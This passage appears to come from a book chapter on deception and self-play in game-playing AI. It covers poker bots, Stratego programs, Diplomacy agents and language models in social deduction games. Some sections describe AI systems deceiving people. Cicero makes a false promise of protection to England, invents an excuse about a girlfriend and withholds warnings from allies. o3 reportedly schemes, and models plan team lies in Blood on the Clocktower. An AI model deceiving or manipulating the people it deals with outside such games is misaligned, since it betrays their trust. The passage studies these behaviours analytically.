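In a small version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. It was 41.3 for a blueprint, 397 after a search that assumed the opponent would keep to the blueprint, and 9.84 after a search with this safeguard. Search also improved ordinary play. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to an earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With full search, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

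Pluribus extended this approach to six players in 2019, without the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on one server for about $144, starting from random play and using no human games. After the first betting round, Pluribus searched on the assumption that every player might later switch between four strategies: the blueprint and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often.

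During its search, Pluribus calculated how it would play every hand it could have, then chose an action for the hand it held. A player who bets only with the best hands gets no calls, so the search has to assign some bets to weak hands too. This is the calculation from our small game, carried out over many hands at once. Carnegie Mellon University published an example of Pluribus winning a hand against professionals with a large bluff.

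Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, after a correction for luck. The standard error was 25, so Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, but by an uncertain margin. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

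Pluribus also departed from professional habits by often opening a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, a move human players traditionally regard as a mistake. It couldn't have learned this by copying people, because its training included no human games.

### DeepNash's bluffs without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the strongest piece, if the Spy attacks first. A player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em, so a program can't work out a plan for each arrangement as Pluribus does for each hand.

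DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching at all. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a neural network that learned both to arrange the pieces and to move them. Its training was based on an equation that biologists use to describe how strategies spread in a population:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{d\tau} = \pi(a)\Big[Q(a) - \sum_{b}\pi(b)\,Q(b)\Big].$$

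Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ at training time $\tau$, and $Q(a)$ is the reward it brings on average. Actions that do better than average become more common. Vieira and Fontanari's liars and believers changed in this way too, and they cycled around equilibrium without settling. DeepNash's training prevented such cycling by changing the reward:

1. Pick a reference policy. An agent pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount.
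2. Train by self-play with this changed reward until the policy settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and repeat.

For small games, mathematicians have proved that the sequence of settled policies converges to an equilibrium. The engineers can therefore use the latest policy without averaging it with older ones. Nobody can check how close DeepNash came to equilibrium in Stratego, because finding a best response to its policy would take too much computing.

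Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffing with games against people. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece of rank 2, as a player would with a 10. The opponent lured the Scout next to a Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In another game, DeepNash moved an unrevealed 10 in a way that the opponent seems to have taken for a bluff with a weaker piece. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

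DeepNash also gave up material to keep the identities of its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it gave that move a probability of zero. Perolat and colleagues think this was because the capture would have revealed the 9.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and placed third among its players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this record overstates its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the top-ranked players it met.

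### Ataraxos against the world champion

Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos. In 2025 it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could test a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

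Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and the training cost less than 8,000 dollars. Its training also reduces cycling by penalising departures from a reference policy that moves at random. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too quickly, play improved fast at first but then became predictable, which often made the program easy to exploit.

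A separate network learned from the self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used these predictions to generate possible arrangements of those pieces. It then played out its candidate moves up to 40 turns ahead, using its move network for both sides, and shifted its probabilities towards the moves that did best. This search took about 1.26 seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds for the move network alone. It raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which would normally mean scoring about 67 percent against the version without search. However, Sokota and colleagues warn that the randomness of good Stratego play distorts such ratings.

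The search had to stay close to the network's own policy. Without that restriction, the rating dropped to 1,733, because the search, which played against a simulated copy of the network while choosing each move, learned to exploit quirks that real opponents didn't share.

Human opponents found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. We might expect this of a bluffing style learned from self-play rather than human games.

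These programs chose their actions in quite different ways during play:

| Program | How it chose an action |
|---|---|
| Libratus | Usually a stored strategy in the first two betting rounds, then search |
| Pluribus | Usually a stored strategy in the first betting round, then search |
| DeepNash | One forward pass, followed by a filter against very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes |
| Ataraxos in Stratego | A network arranged the pieces one at a time without search; search before every move |
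| Ataraxos in its first Barrage matches | One forward pass per move |

Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, and good players bluff more in it. The Ataraxos program for Barrage played its first matches with its network alone because its search wasn't ready. It beat the former world champion Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws, and two other former world champions by wider margins. A network can therefore bluff well enough to beat champions without search, using only the skill stored in its weights. With search, the program beat Niemeijer by 31 games to 14 with 5 draws, although by then he had played 50 games against it and knew its style better.

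Self-play also works in other games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play an online strategy game, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

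### Whether an equilibrium bluff is deception

DeepNash's chase with the Scout fits the definition of tactical deception well. Chasing an 8 is normal behaviour for a 10, so the opponent mistook the Scout for a 10, and DeepNash captured a Spy.

The small bluffing game is less clear-cut. Before a bet, the caller thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bettor has a winning card. The bettor has one in three of every four bets, so after a bet the caller should raise this estimate to 75 percent. That is correct on average, and a caller who knows the equilibrium has no false belief about how the bettor plays. But when the bettor is bluffing, the bet makes the caller more confident that the bettor has a winning card, which is false.

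The bettor's advantage also comes from the policy. A single bluff earns no more than a check against an equilibrium caller, but a policy of bluffing one time in three raises average winnings from 50 chips to 66.7. If every deceptive act must benefit the deceiver, an equilibrium bluff doesn't qualify. That requirement seems too strict, because the policy works only because the caller can't tell bluffs from honest bets, and it would be odd to call the policy deceptive but not the bluffs themselves.

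To do this, the bettor needs only a probability, one third, and a way of choosing at random, and does not have to think about the caller's beliefs. Libratus's blueprint stored such probabilities for a huge number of decision points. DeepNash had no separate model of its opponent, but its designers gave the network an input useful for bluffing, which showed the ranks that each of DeepNash's own pieces could still have, based on what the opponent had seen. The network therefore had information about what any opponent could know, but not about what a particular opponent believed.

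Ataraxos comes closer to modelling an opponent, because it estimates their hidden pieces and simulates their replies. But it learned to make these estimates from games against itself, so when it played Niemeijer, it was estimating which pieces a copy of itself would have had in his position.

The evidence for DeepNash's bluffs is also limited. Perolat and colleagues chose a few striking examples, and they say they use words like "deception" for convenience, as a human observer might. A policy that moves partly at random will sometimes move a Scout like a 10 by chance. A better test would compare how often DeepNash chases strong pieces with a hidden Scout and with one that the opponent has already seen. If it did so only with hidden Scouts, that would show that its behaviour depends on what the opponent could know, as the scrub-jays' behaviour depended on whether another jay had watched them.

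### Adapting to one opponent

A player who knows the opponent's habits can win more than the equilibrium strategy would. Suppose the caller in our game is timid and calls only 40 percent of bets. The equilibrium bettor still wins 66.7 chips on average, but one who always bluffs wins $100 - 50 \times 0.4 = 80$. Against a stubborn caller who calls 90 percent of bets, the bettor does best by never bluffing, which wins $50 + 25 \times 0.9 = 72.5$. But the opponent may adapt too. If the timid caller notices the constant bluffing and starts to call every bet, the bettor's average winnings fall to 50.

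Brown and Sandholm give this danger as one reason their programs don't try to exploit opponents. They add that, except in small games, existing methods of learning an opponent's habits needed too many hands to compete with people. Pluribus never adapted its strategy to the professionals, who played under fixed aliases and could track its habits and one another's.

Each night, Libratus identified the opening bet sizes the professionals had used most, chose some that its blueprint handled only approximately, and computed better replies to them. These replies were meant to work against anyone who bet those amounts, and Libratus learned almost nothing about the professionals as individuals. But their search for weaknesses helped it repair its strategy, and these repairs resemble counter-adaptations in an evolutionary arms race.

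Monkeys deal with the same companions for years, and their deceptions can depend on who is involved. The young monkey's scream gets it food only if its mother outranks the adult that has the food, and the scream would presumably stop working if she learned to ignore false alarms. Self-play towards an equilibrium gives a program little reason to learn about individual opponents, because its strategy is meant to be safe against all of them. Ataraxos could beat Niemeijer without knowing anything about him, but a player who needs allies has to know whom to trust.

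## Diplomacy: negotiation, alliances and human conventions

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, players make little progress without help from rivals, who can withdraw it at any time. This makes it the most similar of the board games to life in a troop of monkeys. Self-play without data from human games produced a program that excelled at six-player poker, but in Diplomacy it produced one that played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

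### How the game works

Each player commands one of the powers of Europe before the First World War and starts with three or four units. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, and the number of centres a player controls limits how many units they can keep. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attacker normally needs support to drive out a defender. Players therefore spend much of their time promising each other support, but these promises aren't binding.

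If the players agree to a draw, a common scoring system gives player $i$, who controls $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

For example, three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres score 59, 33 and 8 percent. The scores always add up to 100 percent, so the average across the seven players is 14.3 percent and the game as a whole is zero-sum. But any two players can both gain at a third's expense, so their dealings are mixed-motive.

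Diplomacy also has a version without messages, called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy. Players still form alliances, but they have to signal them through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### Self-play without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders on a single turn, so DORA uses one network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate how well each player will do from a given position. On each turn of a training game:

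1. The first network proposes a small set of actions for each player.
2. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium for that turn, using the second network's estimates of the positions that could follow.
3. A version of the double oracle method looks for better actions by changing the orders of units that are close together, and adds any it finds to the set.
4. The first network learns to propose the equilibrium actions, and the second learns to predict their results.

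The researchers first tested this method on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which has no alliances. DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. It scored 87 percent overall, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but still exploitable. A program trained only to beat it won 90.5 percent of their games.

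In seven-player Diplomacy without messages, the researchers had one agent of one kind play with six agents of another kind. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
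| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots. It scored above average among DipNets, but they are weak opponents, and a single SearchBot scored 49.4 percent against them.

A single SearchBot among six DORAs was almost wiped out, though it should have done very well if DORA were simply a worse player. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that self-play had found an equilibrium very different from the one people play. When two neighbours want to take a region from a third player, for example, one has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. It may not matter which does which, as long as they agree. A newcomer with the opposite habit will support an attack that never comes, and will attack without support. The drivers in the snowdrift game had the same trouble when their strategies belonged to different equilibria.

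The two DORA runs are the best evidence for this. They used the same method with different random starting points, so they were probably about equally strong, but each did badly when it played among copies of the other.

A starting point taken from human play also affects the result. Another agent trained by self-play after its networks had learned to imitate people. During training, it always chose among actions that the imitation network proposed. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, far better than DORA did, but only 3.2 percent against six DORAs.

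### Self-play with a penalty for unusual play

An agent that starts from human play may still drift away from it as training continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised such drift throughout training. Each player $i$ tries to maximise

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

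Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is its policy and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. $\tau_i$ is a fixed policy that imitates people. The sum measures how far the player's policy departs from the human one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

If the other players' policies stay the same, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose that in some position people attack a neighbour 10 percent of the time and support it 90 percent of the time, and that attacking would raise the agent's expected score by 10 percentage points. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent attacks 23 percent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it almost always attacks. If attacking gains only a tenth of a percentage point, the agent attacks 11 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. With a small penalty, the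 agent can therefore still take large gains, but it follows human habits when the choice hardly affects its score, as is the case for many conventions.

AlphaStar's similar penalty mainly helped it find complicated strategies. In Diplomacy, the penalty also helps the agent predict and coordinate with people. The resulting program, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of $\lambda$ values, some high enough to keep their play close to human habits, but uses a very low value for its own play.

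The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament without messages. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Of the 62 people who took part, 39 played at least five games. The ranking includes them and the four programs:

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
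| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The standard errors are about 4 points, so the scores don't show whether Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but it clearly did much better than DORA. BRBot, which had learned to play against a model of human players without any penalty on its own moves, scored too close to Diplodocus to tell which is better.

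Three expert players also judged games by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three named a Diplodocus version as both the strongest and the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed a good deal about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak.

None of them rated DORA highly. One noted that it seemed to play as if people would make the best move, and didn't allow for vindictiveness. Another complained that it made easily avoidable blunders even when working alone. Unfamiliar conventions therefore probably explain only part of its poor result, and it may also have had blind spots like KataGo's.

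*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus broke with human convention by moving into one of Austria's home centres early on, which players would often treat as an act of war. It ended that game in an extremely strong position. Experienced players learn to avoid this approach, so conventions can also keep people from finding good moves.

### Cicero

Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) presented Cicero, a Meta program that played the full game, including the messages between players.

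For Cicero's dialogue, the researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on text from the internet, and trained it further on 12.9 million messages that people wrote in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. They also used records of human games to train other parts of Cicero to predict what orders a player would give after a particular conversation.

Cicero learned to estimate how good each position was through self-play, with the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus. The players in self-play sent no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computing, so Cicero was never rewarded there for persuading or misleading anyone with words.

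The researchers connected the two parts through what they call intents. An intent is a set of orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. During a turn, Cicero works roughly as follows:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and from its own conversation with that player, assuming that players want to do well but tend to act as people usually do.
2. It chooses the orders that do best against these predictions.
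3. For each message, it combines its own planned orders with orders that the recipient is likely to accept. Among those, it picks the ones that are best for Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message to fit these orders.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's position.
6. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

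Training the language model for step 4 required human messages labelled with the orders behind them. The orders players actually gave would have been unreliable labels, since a sender might have lied or later changed plans. The researchers trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns that passed an automatic check for lies, and used that model's predictions as the labels. Experts judged 93 percent of the finished system's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76 percent when the language model was given neither the plan nor the board.

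In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England, and its orders depended on England's reply. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and moved its own forces away. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90 percent probability and stayed to defend. If England agreed on condition that Cicero also leave two of its own territories open, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place. Cicero allowed for lies by checking whether the other player would gain from breaking their word, and had no separate lie detector.

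Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably made Cicero's mistakes harder to notice.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only in terms of orders for the current turn. It had no model of how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. A monkey that cheats an ally may lose help for months, but Cicero could not take such a loss into account when writing messages.

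### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's researchers describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

In Park and colleagues' strongest example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero can't have made an honest promise and later changed its plan, because it had arranged the attack before making the promise.

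In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design helps to explain how this could happen. Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans at that moment, but it can change those orders later. An intent can also include orders for later turns, which come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year may not reflect any plan. In a test, the filter for messages that contradict the plan caught only 65 percent of them. The excuse about the girlfriend has nothing to do with orders, and the language model most likely wrote what a human player might have written.

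Another filter encouraged silence by removing messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as a warning to the victim of an attack. According to *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, a member of the Cicero team, observed that Cicero sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have hurt its position. Such silence can be tactical deception if an ally takes it to mean that nothing has changed.

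These cases show that Cicero sometimes deceived its allies, but a few selected conversations can't show how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure this in 24 new games. They asked the human players to enter their planned orders before negotiating, then used software to compare plans, messages and final orders. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to make a move and then didn't, and they counted it as persuasion if a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

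| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. But only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The software also checked only specific moves, so it couldn't detect, for example, a false offer of alliance, which is closer to what Cicero did to England.

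The human players, however, marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Their judgement is poor evidence because they knew they were playing against a program, and recipients recognised five of the 45 messages that people admitted were lies to each other.

"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of Cicero's promises about particular moves, at least by the standards of Diplomacy players, but not of how it treated a player it was about to attack.

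Wongkamjan and colleagues also question how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games, but it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games among themselves, with three of the seven able to send messages. Messages about moves gained those three only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Cicero's strength evidently came mostly from tactics, although messages may matter more between people.

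### General-purpose language models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed a separate planner because the language models of 2022 could not play well by themselves. By 2025, researchers were giving general-purpose models a written description of the board and letting them negotiate and choose orders. Any knowledge these models had of Diplomacy came mostly from text in their training data.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had various models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average. Their tactics were often weak. Between 6 and 14 percent of their orders were invalid, and some models left most of their units standing still. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France under the original instructions and nine of ten under the instructions that urged attack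 most aggressively. The model evidently had some of this ability already but didn't use it without such instructions.

Negotiation did not always help the stronger models. Without messages, o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, another strong model, but with messages the two scored almost the same. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI's o1 performed much worse once negotiation was allowed.

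Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises by four models, using another language model as the judge. The models broke 35 to 51 percent of their promises overall, but 66 to 76 percent of promises to support another player's unit and only 10 to 30 percent of promises to stay neutral. The researchers see this as a sign that the models understood which promises would restrict them most. A simpler explanation is that staying neutral requires no action, while a support order is easy to get wrong. The judge counted any failure to act as a broken promise, so many of the broken promises may have been mistakes.

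Every, the company that launched the AI Diplomacy project, reported that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. These reports also call for caution, because the differences could reflect how developers had trained the models to treat users as much as any understanding of the game.

Further training can improve a language model's moves or its messages. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model whose opening moves became more like equilibrium play after training on Diplomacy. Training helped little until its developers divided each turn into a series of smaller decisions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared messages by people and by three fairly small models, and found that the models used tactics such as reassurance and sharing personal thoughts differently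 from people. Training on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations brought the models closer to human style, especially in compliments, apologies and building rapport. But the researchers didn't test whether these models then won more games.

In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play rival states in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with characters based on classical Chinese texts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn while interacting with one another. Its hypotheses include that the agents increasingly offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments and propose formal non-aggression pacts as training goes on. If so, competition would be strengthening forms of diplomacy the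 models already knew from human text, whereas DORA had to develop its conventions from scratch.

### What self-play and human games each contributed

The 2022 work on Diplodocus included a comparison that comes close to separating the two influences. The researchers put each agent into games with a varied group of human-like programs. The agents below had the same network architecture and all searched one turn ahead, but they used human games differently:

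| Agent | Use of human games | Self-play | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeBot | Trained its networks | No | 14% |
| DORA | None | Yes | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | Yes | 15% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | Yes | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | Yes | 29% |

Training only on human games worked about as well as training only by self-play, and combining them doubled the score. Starting from human play added little if training could then drift away from it. The comparison somewhat favours Diplodocus, because most of the programs in the group used the same kind of penalty as it did. But DORA also scored about half as much as Diplodocus in the tournament with people.

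DORA had already beaten top players in the two-player version, where orders work the same way but there are no allies. It therefore seems to have learned the tactics of Diplomacy from self-play, and in the full game it mainly lacked knowledge of how people cooperate. Diplodocus and Cicero gained that knowledge from records of human games, and self-play made them better at tactics than most of the people they had learned from.

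The game records Cicero learned from did not prepare it for people who treated it differently from a human player. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people admitted to lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of their messages to each other. The researchers think players lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. Diplomacy players keep some of their promises because a betrayed neighbour may spend the rest of the game taking revenge. The players in Cicero's training records faced that threat, but Cicero gave its own opponents little reason to fear revenge.

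## Language models in competitive and social games

Researchers test language models in Diplomacy and also in social deduction games, such as Mafia and Werewolf, which consist mostly of talk. In these games, a few players have secret roles and need to deceive the others to avoid discovery, while the others try to identify them from everyone's statements and votes. The rules determine who wins, so training can use the result as a reward without anyone having to judge how good a lie was.

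### How well released models lie and detect lies

Several researchers have tested released models on these games without training them further. The results give a baseline, but they don't show what pretraining alone teaches. Developers don't disclose everything they use in later training, so a model may already have practised bluffing or negotiating. The pretraining text probably also includes plenty of published advice on such games.

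*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Mafia but more complicated. Every player has a role with a special power. The evil players know each other from the start, but the good players don't know who is on which side. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day, all the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

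In each match, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The best player was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its rating was about 430 Elo points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it should win about 92 percent of games between them. This is a large improvement for seven months, but the overall rating doesn't show how much came from lying better and how much from detecting lies better. The models did not learn between matches, so competing in the game did not produce the improvement.

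In one match, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil player whose power would still work after death suggested that the Demon accuse this teammate. The town executed the teammate, and a good player who could learn the roles of executed players confirmed that the teammate was evil. This made the Demon look like an honest Investigator, and the evil team won. A true accusation is normally good evidence that the accuser is honest, so this was tactical deception by a team.

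In another match, an evil player would become the new Demon if the current Demon died. She joined the players who wanted to execute the Demon and proposed executing the Saint next if the game continued. Even the Saint agreed, although executing the Saint would make the evil team win immediately.

Patel chose these examples because they were striking, as field researchers did with many of their records of primate deception. In both examples, the players wrote out their plans in private messages or reasoning. The matches therefore show that models can plan a deception in words, which is easier than deceiving in a single forward pass.

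An earlier experiment with weaker models separated lying from detecting lies. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The detective and the mafioso normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game by choosing whom to believe.

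Costa and Vicente predicted the probability $p$ that the mafioso wins from three numbers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d).$$

Here $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If $m$ is 1 lower than $d$, the mafioso wins 27 percent of games when $v=1$ and 12 percent when $v=2$. If $m$ is 1 higher than $d$, the mafioso wins 73 percent when $v=1$ and 88 percent when $v=2$. A villager who responds more strongly is therefore easier to mislead when the mafioso is more skilled than the detective.

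Each of 140 combinations drawn from ten models played 100 games. On combinations held out of the fit, the formula's squared error was 76.6 percent lower than that of always predicting an even chance. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7 percent of games, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 50.6 percent, about as often as a coin toss. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective and then voted against her.

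Nearly all mafiosi answered an accusation by accusing the detective. Some detectives also made the mafioso's job easy. GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round in 99.8 percent of games, while Llama 3.1 8B kept it hidden throughout 69.9 percent. Speaking last gave detectives an advantage of about 7 percentage points, so the results partly reflected speaking order rather than skill.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared GPT-4o with people in the game Mafia. They had GPT-4o play 35 ten-player games, with two mafiosi in each. Each agent decided when to speak, as people do in a group chat. The researchers then removed the revealed roles from the transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the mafiosi.

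| Result | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guesses named at least one | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Average words per message | 110 | 6 |

Kao and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people in such games. Random guessing also works slightly better on the human games, and adjusting for this reduces the difference in the first measure from 6.3 points to 3.8. The samples are also small. After the first day, GPT-4 Turbo named at least one mafioso in 11 of 35 GPT-4o games and 13 of 28 human ones. By the fourth day it did better on the GPT-4o games than on the human ones, but fewer than ten of each lasted that long.

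The detector was also a model from the same developer as the players. It might have had trouble distinguishing between long, fluent messages, where a person would have noticed something odd. These results don't show whether GPT-4o would fool people more often than another person would.

### Self-play in simple games and tests of reasoning

If competition teaches a language model general skills, training in games should also improve its performance on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, with its role specified in the prompt. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward $R$ was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

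Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play. The training procedure therefore kept a running average $b$ of the results for each role in each game, and strengthened or weakened the model's behaviour according to

$$A = R - b.$$

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, subtracting each player's average from a win's score of 1 gives 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 updates and left the reasoning section empty.

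Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. Playing games raised its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7 percent, so playing worked better than learning from records of play, as it had with TD-Gammon.

A long arms race probably did not cause this gain. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, and Kuhn poker has only three cards, yet training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4 percent. The model probably learned from the games to make better use of reasoning habits it had already picked up from text. Liu and colleagues found examples of such habits, including working through cases and calculating expected values, in both the games and the mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which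 had already had further training, gained only 2.0 points. The improvement carried over to mathematics, but mathematics tests can't show whether a model has become better at dealing with rivals.

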